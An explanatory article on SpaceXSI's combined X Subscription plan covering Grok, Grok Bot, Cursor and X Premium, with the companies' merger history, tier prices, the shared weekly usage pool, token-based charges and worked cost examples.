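# The X Subscription: SpaceXSI's combined plan for Grok, Cursor and X Premium

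## The company and the products behind the plan

The X Subscription is a single monthly plan that combines the Grok chatbot, the Grok Bot AI agent, the Cursor code editor and the paid features of the social network X. SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), the AI unit of Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX, began selling it on 12 October 2026. The plan has a free tier and four paid ones. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists the monthly prices as $8 for Plus, $30 for Premium, $100 for Super and $200 for Ultra. Each paid tier also includes an allowance of AI use that Grok and Cursor share, and the more expensive tiers have larger allowances.

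SpaceX owns all four products. At the start of 2026 it owned none of them, and one, Grok Bot, was not yet on sale.

### The four products

X, formerly Twitter, is a free social network where people post short messages, pictures and video and reply to one another, mostly in public. People who pay get a checkmark beside their name, extra tools for those who publish regularly, and fewer advertisements. The higher tiers remove all advertisements from the timeline, the main stream of posts. Until October the company sold these features separately as X Premium, with a top tier called X Premium+.

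The best public figures for the size of X come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which described the company to investors before it first sold shares to the public. It reports about 550 million monthly users for X and Grok combined at the end of March 2026, and about 350 million posts a day. The user figure is an estimate, because the company has to work out which people use both services and count them once. The post figure may include posts written by AI systems.

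Grok is a family of large language models and also the chatbot that runs on them. Large language models are AI programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write replies. The first Grok model, Grok-1, came out in November 2023. Users can type or talk to the chatbot and ask it to make images and video. They reach it through its own apps and website or through a tab inside X. Grok can also draw on X posts in real time, which SpaceX presents to investors as Grok's main advantage over rival models. About 117 million of X's 550 million monthly users, roughly one in five, used Grok's AI features. Fortune (2026) reported in February that some countries had recently blocked Grok because it produced sexualized deepfake images of women.

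In 2026 the company shifted Grok towards programming and office work. Axios reported on 8 July (*Scoop*, 2026) that the company was pitching its new model, Grok 4.5, more for coding and longer tasks than for casual chat, and had trained it together with Cursor. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August.

Grok Bot is an agent that can do tasks in the user's own software, such as opening an expenses system and filling in a claim, where a chatbot would only explain how to fill in the form. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* describes how the trial version of August 2026 works. The user types a request in a chat window, and Grok Bot carries it out on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a remote server. From there it signs in to the user's tools and moves between them, so the user has to give it access to those accounts. SpaceX's staff were already using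 it for sales, marketing and expenses. The company did not appear to have disclosed which models Grok Bot runs on. The trial was open only to subscribers of SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium, which were some of the most expensive plans.

Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and changing code. Anysphere, a San Francisco startup, launched it in 2023. At first, its AI features suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed. Programmers now hand much of the work to coding agents. The programmer describes a task in ordinary language, such as adding a page where customers can reset their passwords. The agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the program or its tests, reads the error messages and tries again, and the programmer reviews the result. A local agent runs on the programmer's own computer, while a cloud agent runs on a remote server and can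 keep working after the laptop is shut.

An agent of this kind uses far more computing power than a chatbot because the model has to process the code again at each step. A person who only chats with Grok and a person who codes all day in Cursor may therefore pay the same subscription but cost the company very different amounts.

Cursor also differs from Grok in offering models from several makers. Its users can choose SpaceXSI's Grok models, Cursor's own Composer, or outside models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Cursor grew very fast with this approach. In April, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, put it at more than a million daily users, with revenue running at $2 billion a year.

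### How they came under one owner

Musk founded xAI, the company that made Grok, in 2023. He already ran SpaceX and owned X, which he had bought as Twitter in 2022, but the three were separate companies. xAI acquired X's parent company on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI, and X with it, on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's filing, which gives both dates, treats the mergers as deals between companies under common control because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. Under the accounting rules for such deals, SpaceX restated its past results to include xAI and X, so its published figures for 2025 include both businesses even though it did not own them until 2026.

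The announcement of the second merger did not mention or hint at a consumer subscription. Fortune noted that Musk's post left out Grok and focused on expanding AI in space, free of Earth's limits.

Cursor came next, through a less usual arrangement. Musk's AI business had few corporate customers and had been through job cuts and restructurings, while Cursor had the professional programmers it lacked. On 21 April 2026 SpaceX published a 72-word announcement about the two companies. PitchBook took it to mean that SpaceX had agreed either to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion for joint work, but complained that the announcement did not make clear whether the agreement was binding. The Washington news station WTOP (2026) described the agreement as a right to buy.

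The June filing shows that the second reading is correct. SpaceX and Anysphere had signed two agreements. Under the first, SpaceX would supply computing capacity on its clusters of GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models, and the two companies would work together on improving Grok and perhaps on new models. The second gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor at a price fixed in advance. If SpaceX gave up the option, or if Cursor ended the deal over a serious breach by SpaceX, SpaceX would owe a termination fee of $1.5 billion and a further $8.5 billion for services. Those sums make up the $10 billion in the April announcement.

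The price was fixed at $60.0 billion, payable in SpaceX shares if the purchase closed after SpaceX had gone public. SpaceX would calculate the number of shares by dividing $60.0 billion by its average share price, weighted by trading volume, over the seven trading days before closing. If SpaceX's share price had fallen over the summer, Cursor's owners would therefore have received more shares with the same total value at closing, and SpaceX's existing shareholders would have owned a smaller part of the company.

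PitchBook estimated that $60 billion was thirty times Cursor's yearly revenue. Its analysts saw the purchase as a bet that computing power was the constraint on AI products, and the $10 billion alternative as a hedge in case the bet looked wrong. That interpretation fits the first of the two agreements, which is about computing capacity and model training, and what Cursor later said about the benefits.

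SpaceX listed its shares in June and announced the following week that it would exercise its option to buy Cursor, which would become a wholly owned subsidiary in the third quarter. The purchase took effect on 14 August 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Cursor (2026) confirmed it the same day and told customers to expect stronger models at lower cost because it could now use SpaceX's computers. It gave Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early example. OpenAI responded to the change of owner two weeks later by saying that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026).

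The AI unit changed its name twice, so older documents use different names for it. The filing of 1 June still uses xAI, and by 8 July Axios was calling the unit SpaceXAI. On 4 October Musk posted that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. According to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) and Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026), this followed President Donald Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Grok, Cursor and X kept their names, and pages from the summer that mention SpaceXAI refer to the same business that now sells The X Subscription.

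### The launch

The tiers leaked in early October. The company officially launched them on 12 October, eight days after Musk's post about the new name. Moon (2026) covered the launch the next morning in *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription*. Smith (2026), writing for software developers on 15 October in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X*, still explained that SpaceXSI was the former xAI.

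SpaceXSI opened the plan to new customers on the first day and said it would reach everyone globally over the next few days. People who already paid for SuperGrok, Cursor or X Premium had to wait for an option to switch, which the company was adding to their billing settings in stages. They could also keep their old plan at its old price. Those who switched would get a refund for the unused part of what they had paid. Because many existing subscribers had opened their Cursor account when Cursor was an independent company, SpaceXSI also linked to a page for combining accounts.

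### Tokens, list prices and keys

According to the launch announcement, outside models remain available in Cursor on Premium and above, but SpaceXSI charges for them separately, "at API list prices, through top-ups". A top-up is a purchase of prepaid credit. Understanding "API list prices" requires some background on how AI companies measure and sell the use of their models.

Companies measure the use of a model in tokens, which are small pieces of text, often parts of words. In ordinary English, four tokens make about three words. Images can be broken into tokens too. Companies count both the tokens that go into the model, such as the user's question and any attached files, and the tokens that the model writes in reply. Output usually costs several times as much per token as input.

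An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program uses another. When a developer builds a product on someone else's model, the product sends its requests through the API and the model's maker charges for the tokens. The API list price is the price that the maker publishes for this, normally in dollars per million tokens, before any discount that a large customer might negotiate. The charge for a request is then:

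charge = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

A hypothetical model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A programmer sends it 40,000 tokens of code and asks it to fix a fault, and it replies with 2,000 tokens. The input costs 12 cents and the output 3 cents, so the request costs 15 cents. A coding agent may call the model dozens of times in a single job, and thirty such calls would cost $4.50, more than half the monthly price of Plus. The bill might well be lower, because makers often charge less for text the model has just processed.

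A programmer can also pay for an outside model through an option called "bring your own key". A key is a secret string of characters that a model's maker issues to a customer and uses to identify which account to charge. The programmer opens an account directly with a maker such as Anthropic, obtains a key and enters it in Cursor's settings. Cursor then sends the key with each request. In the example above, the maker would bill the programmer directly for the 15 cents, and any prepaid credit with SpaceXSI would stay the same.

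## What each tier includes

The biggest step up in features is from Plus ($8) to Premium ($30). Plus includes X's basic paid features and a restricted version of Cursor. Premium removes most of the restrictions and adds Grok Bot. Super and Ultra cost far more than Premium but mostly add a larger AI usage allowance and priority when the service is busy.

### Prices

SpaceXSI's *Pricing* still listed the launch prices in late November 2026. Subscribers can also pay annually. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists annual rates equal to ten monthly payments at every paid tier, so paying annually saves a sixth.

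| Tier | Per month | Per year | AI use | What it adds in Grok | What it adds in Cursor | What it adds on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | Limited | Some chat requests | Some use of the coding agent, chat and code completion | Posting, replying and following |
| Plus | $8 | $80 | Base amount | Voice, Imagine and Build; access to the Grok API, at extra cost | A larger allowance, with fixed model settings | Checkmark, fewer ads, creator tools, analytics |
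| Premium | $30 | $300 | 4 times Plus | Grok Bot, faster replies | Cloud agents, automations, code hosting, code review, choice of settings; outside models, at extra cost | No ads on most surfaces, preferred @handle, higher reply boost |
| Super | $100 | $1,000 | 15 times Plus | Longer, sharper video; faster replies | Priority at peak times | Nothing more |
| Ultra | $200 | $2,000 | 50 times Plus | Earliest access to new products and models | Earliest access to new products and models | Nothing more |

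These prices exclude tax. Upgrades take effect immediately and downgrades at the end of the billing period, according to Cursor's *Pricing and plans*. Subscribers must cancel at least 24 hours before renewal to avoid another charge.

Both companies quote the new plan in US dollars, and neither lists a separate price for buying it through Apple's or Google's app store. *X Launches Unified Subscription Bundling Grok, Cursor and Premium* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives Indian readers a figure of about 800 rupees for Plus, but this is a currency conversion of the $8 price rather than a local price. Cursor does have a local price in India for Start, an older plan that it treats as equivalent to Plus. Start is 649 rupees a month including tax, and only existing subscribers can keep it.

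### Free and Plus

People on the Free tier can chat with Grok up to a daily limit and use X as any unpaid member does. In Cursor, they get the agent, the chat window and Tab completions, which are suggestions that appear as a programmer types. All three run on Cursor models, meaning Grok and Composer.

Plus adds the rest of the Grok app: Voice for spoken conversation, Imagine for pictures and video, and Build for coding. SpaceXSI also lists access to the Grok API as a benefit of Plus, but it charges separately for API use at its standard rates.

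In Cursor, Plus subscribers can use the agent but cannot change how the models run. Cursor fixes three settings:

- Fast mode, which returns answers sooner, is off.
- Effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers, is at medium.
- Grok 4.7 has a context window of 256,000 tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and this one would hold about 190,000 words of ordinary English.

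The window is large enough for many programming projects, and medium effort may be adequate for routine changes. The missing features matter more to a professional. Plus has no cloud agents, so a long job can't continue after the user shuts the laptop. It also lacks Cursor's code hosting, code review and Auto, which lets Cursor choose a model for each request.

Plus subscribers also cannot use Claude, GPT or Gemini in Cursor. They cannot buy prepaid credit for those models or connect their own API keys. A programmer with an Anthropic account, for example, has to upgrade to Premium to use Claude in Cursor. SpaceXSI more likely blocks personal keys to make programmers choose Premium than to save money, because Cursor would bear only some processing costs if they used their own keys. SpaceXSI recommends Plus for "social creators with limited AI usage".

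The official pages disagree about which models Plus includes. SpaceXSI lists "Latest Grok models" as a Premium addition, which suggests that Plus subscribers get older ones. Cursor's *Pricing* has the same line and a footnote that limits Plus to Grok models. But Cursor's documentation lists Grok 4.7, the newest Grok model Cursor offers, for Plus subscribers, along with Grok 4.6, Grok 4.5 and Cursor's own Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Usage and limits* lists the same four models for every paid plan, as did its help page on 27 November.

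The documentation is the better source because it names the models and their settings, while the price pages give only a short label. It indicates that Plus includes both Grok 4.7 and Composer 2.5 inside Cursor. Whether Plus subscribers also get Grok 4.7 in the Grok chatbot is less certain, because Cursor describes the model settings only for its own agent. "Latest" could also refer to future releases, which might reach Premium subscribers first.

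### Premium

Premium is the cheapest tier with Grok Bot, which only some of the most expensive plans included during the August trial. SpaceXSI's *FAQ* describes Grok Bot as running on "a persistent cloud computer", so its remote machine stays in place between tasks. Grok Bot has connectors to other software, an approval system, and routines for recurring work. It is separate from the Grok chatbot and is not in the ordinary Grok app.

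For programmers, Premium adds most of what Plus lacks:

- Cloud agents can take on long jobs, and automations start agents on a schedule or in response to an event.
- Origin hosts a project's code online.
- Bugbot reviews changes to the code and points out likely mistakes.
- Outside models become available, at an extra charge.

Premium subscribers can also turn on Fast mode and choose the effort level, such as high effort for a bug that is hard to trace or lower effort for renaming a variable. They get Auto too, but only in its Cost mode. Cursor reserves the other two Auto modes, Balance and Intelligence, for business customers.

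The gains in the Grok app are less clear. SpaceXSI promises "Faster Chat responses" but gives no speeds. It also lists making AI images and videos as a benefit of Premium, even though Plus already includes Imagine, the tool that makes them. Premium subscribers can make more because their allowance is four times as large, but SpaceXSI does not explain whether they also get better quality or types of video that Plus lacks.

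### Super and Ultra

In its launch announcement, SpaceXSI describes both Super and Ultra only as "All of the above features". According to the price page, Super subscribers can also make 15-second videos in 1080p and get priority at peak times and even faster replies, while Ultra subscribers get new products and models first. Cursor mentions only the priority and early access, which suggests that Super and Ultra unlock no coding tools that Premium lacks.

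The main attraction of Super and Ultra is the larger allowance. Cursor recommends Super for people who use its agent every day, and Ultra for those who run several agents or automations. These users could exhaust the Premium allowance quickly.

Priority access is hard to value because neither company publishes waiting times for the different tiers. It could matter a lot to a programmer who works when demand is highest, but hardly at all to someone who leaves agents running overnight. Early access is just as vague, with no stated interval between a release to Ultra subscribers and one to everyone else.

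SpaceXSI may also limit the video benefit in the new tiers. According to its help page of 13 November, which still refers to the older SuperGrok plans, each tier has a cap on 720p videos, and videos after that come out at 480p. The price page gives no figure for a cap.

### The features on X

The Plus tier includes the checkmark. SpaceXSI calls it the "Premium checkmark", a name left over from X Premium, but it doesn't require the $30 Premium tier. Before the launch, X required all paying subscribers to confirm a phone number and set additional conditions for the checkmark, so payment alone may not be enough.

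Plus subscribers also get analytics, which show how their posts perform, and tools for people who publish regularly. Across Plus and Premium, the paid features include:

- editing posts and writing longer ones
- publishing articles
- downloading videos and playing them in the background
- earning money from posts and from a creator's own subscribers.

Premium adds a preferred @handle (the name that identifies an account) and a higher reply boost, which makes a subscriber's replies more prominent under other people's posts. The boost is probably more useful to someone trying to build an audience than to someone who mainly reads.

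At launch, SpaceXSI said that higher tiers would remove ads from the timeline "entirely", but its price page lists ad-free scrolling on "some surfaces" for Plus and "most surfaces" for Premium. Both statements can be true if the timeline is ad-free and the remaining ads appear elsewhere on X, such as in search results or under posts. This is the most plausible reading, but SpaceXSI does not list the surfaces. Premium subscribers will probably still see some ads on X, and paying for Super or Ultra does not appear to remove any more of them.

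The plan also includes better terms on X Money, X's financial service. Plus and Premium subscribers both get 3% cashback and a 6.00% annual percentage yield (a year's interest on a balance, including compounding). Plus subscribers must set up direct deposit to get that yield, but Premium subscribers don't have to.

For some people, the extra interest from X Money could pay for Plus. Someone who keeps $4,000 there for a year would earn $240, compared with $160 in a savings account that paid 4%. The $80 difference equals the annual price of Plus, assuming the X Money rate lasts all year and applies to the whole balance. The interest is a poor reason to choose Premium, which costs $220 a year more than Plus and offers the same two rates.

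### Teams and Enterprise

Kanchwala noted that it was unclear at launch how the plan would work for teams and whether companies could still buy Cursor on its own. Cursor now sells its editor to new customers only as part of The X Subscription, and it offers two business versions, Teams and Enterprise.

A company on Teams pays for each seat, or paid user. Seats cost $30 a month for Premium, $100 for Super and $200 for Ultra, according to Cursor's *Team Pricing*. Individuals pay the same and get the same weekly allowance. Teams cannot buy Plus seats, but they can mix the other tiers. For example, a team with three Premium seats and one Super seat would pay $190 a month.

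There is also a Free seat, which has no allowance from the team. It could suit a manager who handles the bills but does not write code. Anyone in a Free seat who uses Grok or Cursor draws on their personal plan, or on the small free allowance if they don't have a plan.

Teams pay the same price per seat as individuals and also get central billing, usage statistics and privacy settings that apply to everyone on the team. Staff can log in with their work accounts through single sign-on. SpaceXSI advertises compliance with SOC 2, a standard that auditors use to check how a company protects its customers' data. Unlike individuals, teams pay a small surcharge on some outside models.

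Administrators can add people at any time and pay only for the rest of the billing period. When someone leaves, the company keeps paying for the empty seat until an administrator reduces the number of seats, though the next person to join can take it over. Administrators can set monthly limits on extra spending for the whole team and for each member. If the team reaches its limit, paid extra use stops until the next month or an administrator raises the limit, even if the team still has prepaid credit.

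Cursor has used the name Premium for two different seats. Before October, it sold a Teams seat called Premium for $120 a month, which existing teams can keep. Cursor treats that older seat as comparable to today's $100 Super seat, not the new $30 Premium seat.

Enterprise has no published price. Its main advantage over Teams is that everyone in the company draws on one shared allowance. On Teams, a programmer who runs out cannot use a colleague's leftover allowance, so the team has to buy credit or wait for the weekly reset. Enterprise customers can also pay by invoice, keep audit logs and create or remove staff accounts automatically through a system called SCIM. SpaceXSI offers them volume discounts and a choice of where it stores their data. Cursor recommends Teams to companies that are happy to manage the service themselves, and Enterprise to those that need priority support or stricter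 security controls.

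## How the shared weekly usage pool works

SpaceXSI and Cursor call the shared weekly allowance a usage pool. Making videos in the Grok app leaves less of it for coding. Once the pool is empty, the subscriber can wait for the weekly reset, buy credit or move to a higher tier. The companies publish how the tiers' pools compare, but not how much work each pool allows.

### From request to reset

Suppose a Premium subscriber asks Cursor's agent to add a password reset page to a website. The request uses the pool if the subscriber picks a Cursor model, or prepaid credit if they pick an outside model such as Claude.

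Requests draw on the same weekly pool whichever product sends them. Cursor counts use of the agent in its editor, the command-line version, cloud agents, Grok Bot and the Grok apps. SpaceXSI also counts the Grok tab on X. In the Grok apps, chat, voice, images and video all count toward the pool.

These activities use up the pool at very different speeds. SpaceXSI first introduced a shared weekly pool in June 2026 for the older SuperGrok plans, and it covered only Grok products. In a help page from July, SpaceXSI explained that how much of the pool each product uses depends on the computing power it needs, so a high-quality video uses far more than a chat message. The company gives no exchange rate, such as how many chat messages equal one video.

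For coding, the best guide is Cursor's price list for its own models, which applies once the pool runs out. It has a lower price for cached input, the text a model has just processed. In the example, the agent might call the model 20 times and send about 60,000 tokens each time, for a total of 1.2 million input tokens, of which perhaps 1 million would be cached. If each reply is 1,500 tokens, the output totals 30,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows what this job would cost at the prices listed in late November.

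| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $0.38 |
| Grok 4.7, 4.6 or 4.5 | $2 | $0.50 | $6 | $1.08 |
| Composer 2.5, Fast | $3 | $0.50 | $15 | $1.55 |
| Grok 4.7 or 4.6, Fast | $4 | $1 | $12 | $2.16 |
| Grok 4.5, Fast | $4 | $1 | $18 | $2.34 |

Composer costs about a third as much as Grok 4.7. Fast mode doubles Grok's price but roughly quadruples Composer's, so Composer in Fast mode costs more than Grok at normal speed. Grok 4.7 also costs twice as much when a request contains more than 256,000 input tokens, or three times as much with Fast mode on.

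The pool may not run down in exactly these proportions. Cursor says only that different models use it at different rates. In June, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *How much is Composer 2.5 subsidized in Cursor?* noted that there was no evidence the allowance was proportional to public prices. The commenter still reasoned that a cheaper model would use less, and chose Composer without Fast mode to make the allowance last. This also makes sense for routine changes on the new plan.

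The cost of a task also depends on how much output the model produces. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 has the same token prices as Grok 4.6 but produces far more output for the same task, which roughly doubles the cost of a task at the highest effort setting. Premium subscribers who raise the effort level could therefore use up their pool much sooner.

For individual subscribers, Auto always draws on the pool, whichever model it chooses. However, the main agent can start subagents, which handle part of a job, and Cursor warns that these sometimes run an outside model while the menu still shows Auto, Grok or Composer. Cursor charges those requests to prepaid credit.

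Subscribers can check their remaining usage in Cursor's editor settings or on the Usage page of the Grok dashboard. The dashboard shows how much of the week's pool they have used, the date of the next reset and any prepaid credit. On the SuperGrok plans, the meter showed usage as a percentage with a breakdown by product, so subscribers could see, for example, whether video accounted for most of their weekly usage. The pool refills at each reset, and any unused amount is lost.

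### When the pool runs out

Cursor shows a notification in the editor when the pool is empty. Cursor promises never to reduce the quality or speed of requests at that point, so the subscriber does not get a weaker model for the rest of the week.

Waiting for the weekly reset is free but can take up to seven days. SuperGrok subscribers who ran out could still use Grok's chat and voice within the limits for unpaid users, which reset on a separate schedule. For the new plan, SpaceXSI's price page mentions only waiting or buying a top-up.

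Top-up credit pays for Cursor models at the prices in the table. The weekly reset does not affect it, but it expires 365 days after purchase. The smallest top-up on the SuperGrok plans was $5.

Subscribers who do not want to stop working can turn on Auto Top-up, which buys more credit whenever the balance falls below a level they choose. They can also set a monthly limit on paid extra use. This limit applies to the credit they spend, however much they hold, so the two settings can interact in a slightly odd way. Suppose a subscriber has $20 of credit, sets Auto Top-up to add $20 whenever the balance falls below $5, and sets a monthly limit of $50:

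1. After $16 of use, the balance is $4 and Auto Top-up raises it to $24.
2. After another $20 of use, the balance is again $4 and Auto Top-up again raises it to $24.
3. After another $14 of use, the subscriber reaches the $50 limit and paid use stops, with $10 still in the account.

The subscriber has now paid $60 for credit and used $50 of it. The remaining $10 is available the following month.

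Prepayment on The X Subscription gives some protection against surprise bills, because Grok Bot has no balance to spend if a subscriber has no credit and has turned Auto Top-up off. For anyone who uses Auto Top-up, a monthly limit is a sensible precaution, especially if agents run overnight. In August, a user on an older Cursor plan complained in the forum thread *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand* that Grok Bot had moved from included to paid use without an alert. A second user reported the same thing with only 30% of the weekly limit used. These are only two accounts, both of an early version.

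Upgrading is better value than buying credit for people who regularly use up their weekly allowance. SpaceXSI told SuperGrok subscribers in July that each action costs more with purchased credit than with the allowance, and recommended credit for occasional use.

### Why the Grok API is separate

The pool does not cover calls to the Grok API. A subscriber who writes a program that sorts customer emails with Grok therefore pays separately for each email, even in a week when they have usage left in the pool.

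SpaceXSI does not explain this rule, but the price difference between the pool and purchased credit may be the reason. If the pool is the cheaper way to buy Grok, developers who could use it for API calls would have little reason to pay the API price. They could build a product on a $200 subscription and sell Grok's answers to their own customers. A program can also run all day and use the full allowance every week, which few people do by chatting.

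The separation may be new. The July help page listed the API among the products on SuperGrok's usage meter, so the older pool may have covered some API calls.

### Usage per dollar

One unit is a week's allowance on Plus. Premium includes 4 units a week, Super 15 and Ultra 50. The table compares these allowances with each plan's monthly price.

| Tier | Monthly price | Units per week | Units per dollar | Step up from the tier below | Price per added unit |
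|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $8 | 1 | 0.125 | $8 for 1 unit | $8.00 |
| Premium | $30 | 4 | 0.133 | $22 for 3 units | $7.33 |
| Super | $100 | 15 | 0.15 | $70 for 11 units | $6.36 |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 | 0.25 | $100 for 35 units | $2.86 |

The tiers below Ultra offer hardly any bulk discount. Super costs more than twelve times as much as Plus but gives only 20% more use per dollar. Super provides 15 units for $100 a month, and upgrading to Ultra adds 35 units for another $100. Annual payment lowers every tier's price by the same proportion, so the comparison still holds.

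The figures slightly understate the value of AI use on the cheaper tiers, Plus and Premium, because part of their price pays for features on X. The extra $100 for Ultra pays mostly for AI use.

This pricing favors a single person who uses Grok and Composer heavily every week. One programmer on Ultra gets 50 units for $200, the same amount two programmers on Super pay for a total of 30. But an Ultra subscriber has to use at least 30 of the 50 units to pay as little per unit used as a Super subscriber who uses all 15.

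Ultra offers 50 times the use of Plus for 25 times the price. In July 2025, the software developer Willison pointed out in *cursor clarifying our pricing* that Cursor and Anthropic gave the same discount on their top plans, with 20 times the use for 10 times the price. Willison thought that most professional programmers could justify one $200 subscription but not two, which would tie them to whichever company they chose. The X Subscription gives programmers another reason to stay with one company's models, because the Ultra discount applies to Grok and Composer but not to Claude or GPT.

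### Working in bursts

A weekly pool suits people who do about the same amount of work each week. Consider two freelancers on Premium who each need 12 units over four weeks. One uses 3 units a week and never runs out. The other needs all 12 in the week before a deadline and runs out after 4. The 12 unused units from the other three weeks don't carry over, whereas a monthly pool of 16 units would have covered the job.

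The second freelancer could buy credit for the missing 8 units or pay an extra $70 for a month of Super, whose 15 weekly units would be enough. Planning around the reset date may also help. If the pool refills on a Wednesday, work that runs from Monday to Friday can draw on two weeks' allowances, which total 8 units on Premium.

The weekly reset limits the damage from a mistake. An agent that spends all night repeating a failed test could empty a monthly pool and leave the subscriber with nothing for several weeks. With a weekly pool, the wait is at most seven days. SpaceXSI promises in its marketing that "one heavy day never wipes out your whole month", though a heavy day can still use up the whole week's pool.

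### The missing base figure

SpaceXSI and Cursor do not publish the size of the base unit in tokens, dollars or tasks. Buyers know that Premium includes four times as much use as Plus, but they cannot tell whether either plan would cover a week of their work.

Cursor disclosed more about its older plans, at least for part of their allowance. According to a reply in the forum thread *How much usage is available on the $200 subscription?*, those plans included $20, $70 or $400 of use at API prices. The person who started the thread had seen Ultra advertised both as $400 of use and as "20x usage limits", and thought the claims conflicted because they had miscalculated twenty times $20 as $4,000 instead of $400. Because the base figure was published, anyone could check the multiple, which buyers of the new plan cannot do.

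Even on the older plans, Cursor did not give a figure for the part of the allowance that covered its own models. In a forum thread from the summer, *Question about First-party models pool limits*, its staff declined to give an exact multiple and advised the customer to watch the usage counter while working.

A user could turn that advice into a measurement by running a job with a known number of tokens, using nothing else in the meantime, and noting how far the meter moves. If the $1.08 job in the earlier example used 3% of the week's pool, the whole pool would be worth about $36 at Cursor's prices. One short job would not be enough, because if the meter rounds to whole percentages, the true figure could be anywhere from $31 to $43. The user would also have to repeat the test for each model and for products such as video.

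The available user reports fall well short of this. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), published five days before the launch, collects complaints from subscribers to several AI coding plans. One person on Cursor's old $200 plan had used about 21% of a month's quota on a single small task, but with Claude Opus 5.5, an outside model that the new pool does not cover. TokenPlans warns that its quotations come from the loudest users and are not measurements.

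송 (2026), in *머스크 “그록 봇 서빙 비용, 매출 대비 지속 불가능”*, repeats figures from the website Basenor for video on the SuperGrok plans. Ordinary subscribers could make about 15 videos in 24 hours, and those on the $300 plan about 80 in each reset period, down from more than 100 early in the year. These figures come from a single outlet, SpaceXSI has not confirmed them, and they don't show how much coding the new pool allows.

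SpaceXSI's own claims imply a rough minimum for the pool's size. If purchased credit cost SuperGrok subscribers more per action than their allowance did, the allowance on the $30 plan must have been worth more than $30 a month at standard prices. At launch, SpaceXSI said that each comparable new tier gives more use per dollar than the plan it replaces. Premium also costs $30, so if both claims are right, Premium's pool was worth more than $30 a month at launch, or about $7 a week. That would cover at least six jobs like the password page with Grok 4.7. The Plus tier, with a quarter of the allowance, would cover at least one. The real amounts could be several times larger.

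By the same estimate, one extra unit bought as credit costs more than $7.50 a month, so the additional $100 for Ultra over Super would buy no more than about 13 units of credit. Someone who regularly needs more than 28 units a week would probably save money with Ultra. For someone who needs between 15 and 28, the cheaper plan depends on the figure that the companies do not publish.

The allowance can also change after a person subscribes. *Ілон Маск обмежує ліміти Grok Bot через «неприйнятно високі» витрати* (Сизов, 2026) reports that over the weekend of 31 October, some Grok Bot users' weekly usage rose from 50% to 100% overnight, although they had not used it during that time. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) describes a user who ran out four days before the reset and asked Musk for a new allowance. Musk replied that the cost of running Grok Bot had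 been unsustainably high relative to revenue. Grok Bot had about 800,000 paid weekly users at the time, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Сизов treats the reply as confirmation that the jump was not a fault, but 송 notes that Musk gave no figures and did not say what had changed. The meter would go from 50% to 100% if the company halved the pool partway through the week, or if it doubled the usage it counts for Grok Bot and recalculated what people had already used. If SpaceXSI halved the pool on every tier, Premium would still include four times as much as Plus and the price page would look the same. Anyone who had measured their allowance in October would have to measure it again.

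## How outside models are charged inside Cursor

Premium, Super and Ultra subscribers pay for every request they send to Claude, GPT or Gemini in Cursor. Cursor deducts the API list price from their prepaid credit. The monthly fee covers none of this use, so a Premium subscriber with a full pool but no credit needs a personal API key to use Claude. Free and Plus subscribers cannot use outside models at all. In August, Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded that Cursor's older plans, from Pro upward, included some use of outside models.

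The list price for outside models is the same on every tier, and the larger allowance on Super and Ultra works only with Grok and Composer. Someone who codes mainly with Claude therefore gains little from either tier.

### A worked example

Suppose a programmer's coding agent uses 0.5 million tokens of fresh input, 5 million of cached input and 0.1 million of output in an afternoon. Most of an agent's input is usually cached.

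GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, costs $4 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.40 of cached input and $20 of output. The job costs:

0.5 × $4 + 5 × $0.40 + 0.1 × $20 = $2.00 + $2.00 + $2.00 = $6.00

With Grok 4.7, at $2, $0.50 and $6, the same tokens cost:

0.5 × $2 + 5 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $6 = $1.00 + $2.50 + $0.60 = $4.10

The programmer pays the $4.10 only if the week's pool is empty. Otherwise, the Grok job uses part of the pool at no extra cost.

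The table applies the same sum to other models, using the rates in Cursor's *Models & Pricing* in late November 2026.

| Model | Maker | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $9.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | $6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $5.00 |
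| Grok 4.7, once the pool is empty | SpaceXSI | $2 | $0.50 | $6 | $4.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $2 | $0.20 | $12 | $3.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | $2 | $0.20 | $12 | $3.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $2.50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $2.50 |
| Composer 2.5, once the pool is empty | Cursor | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
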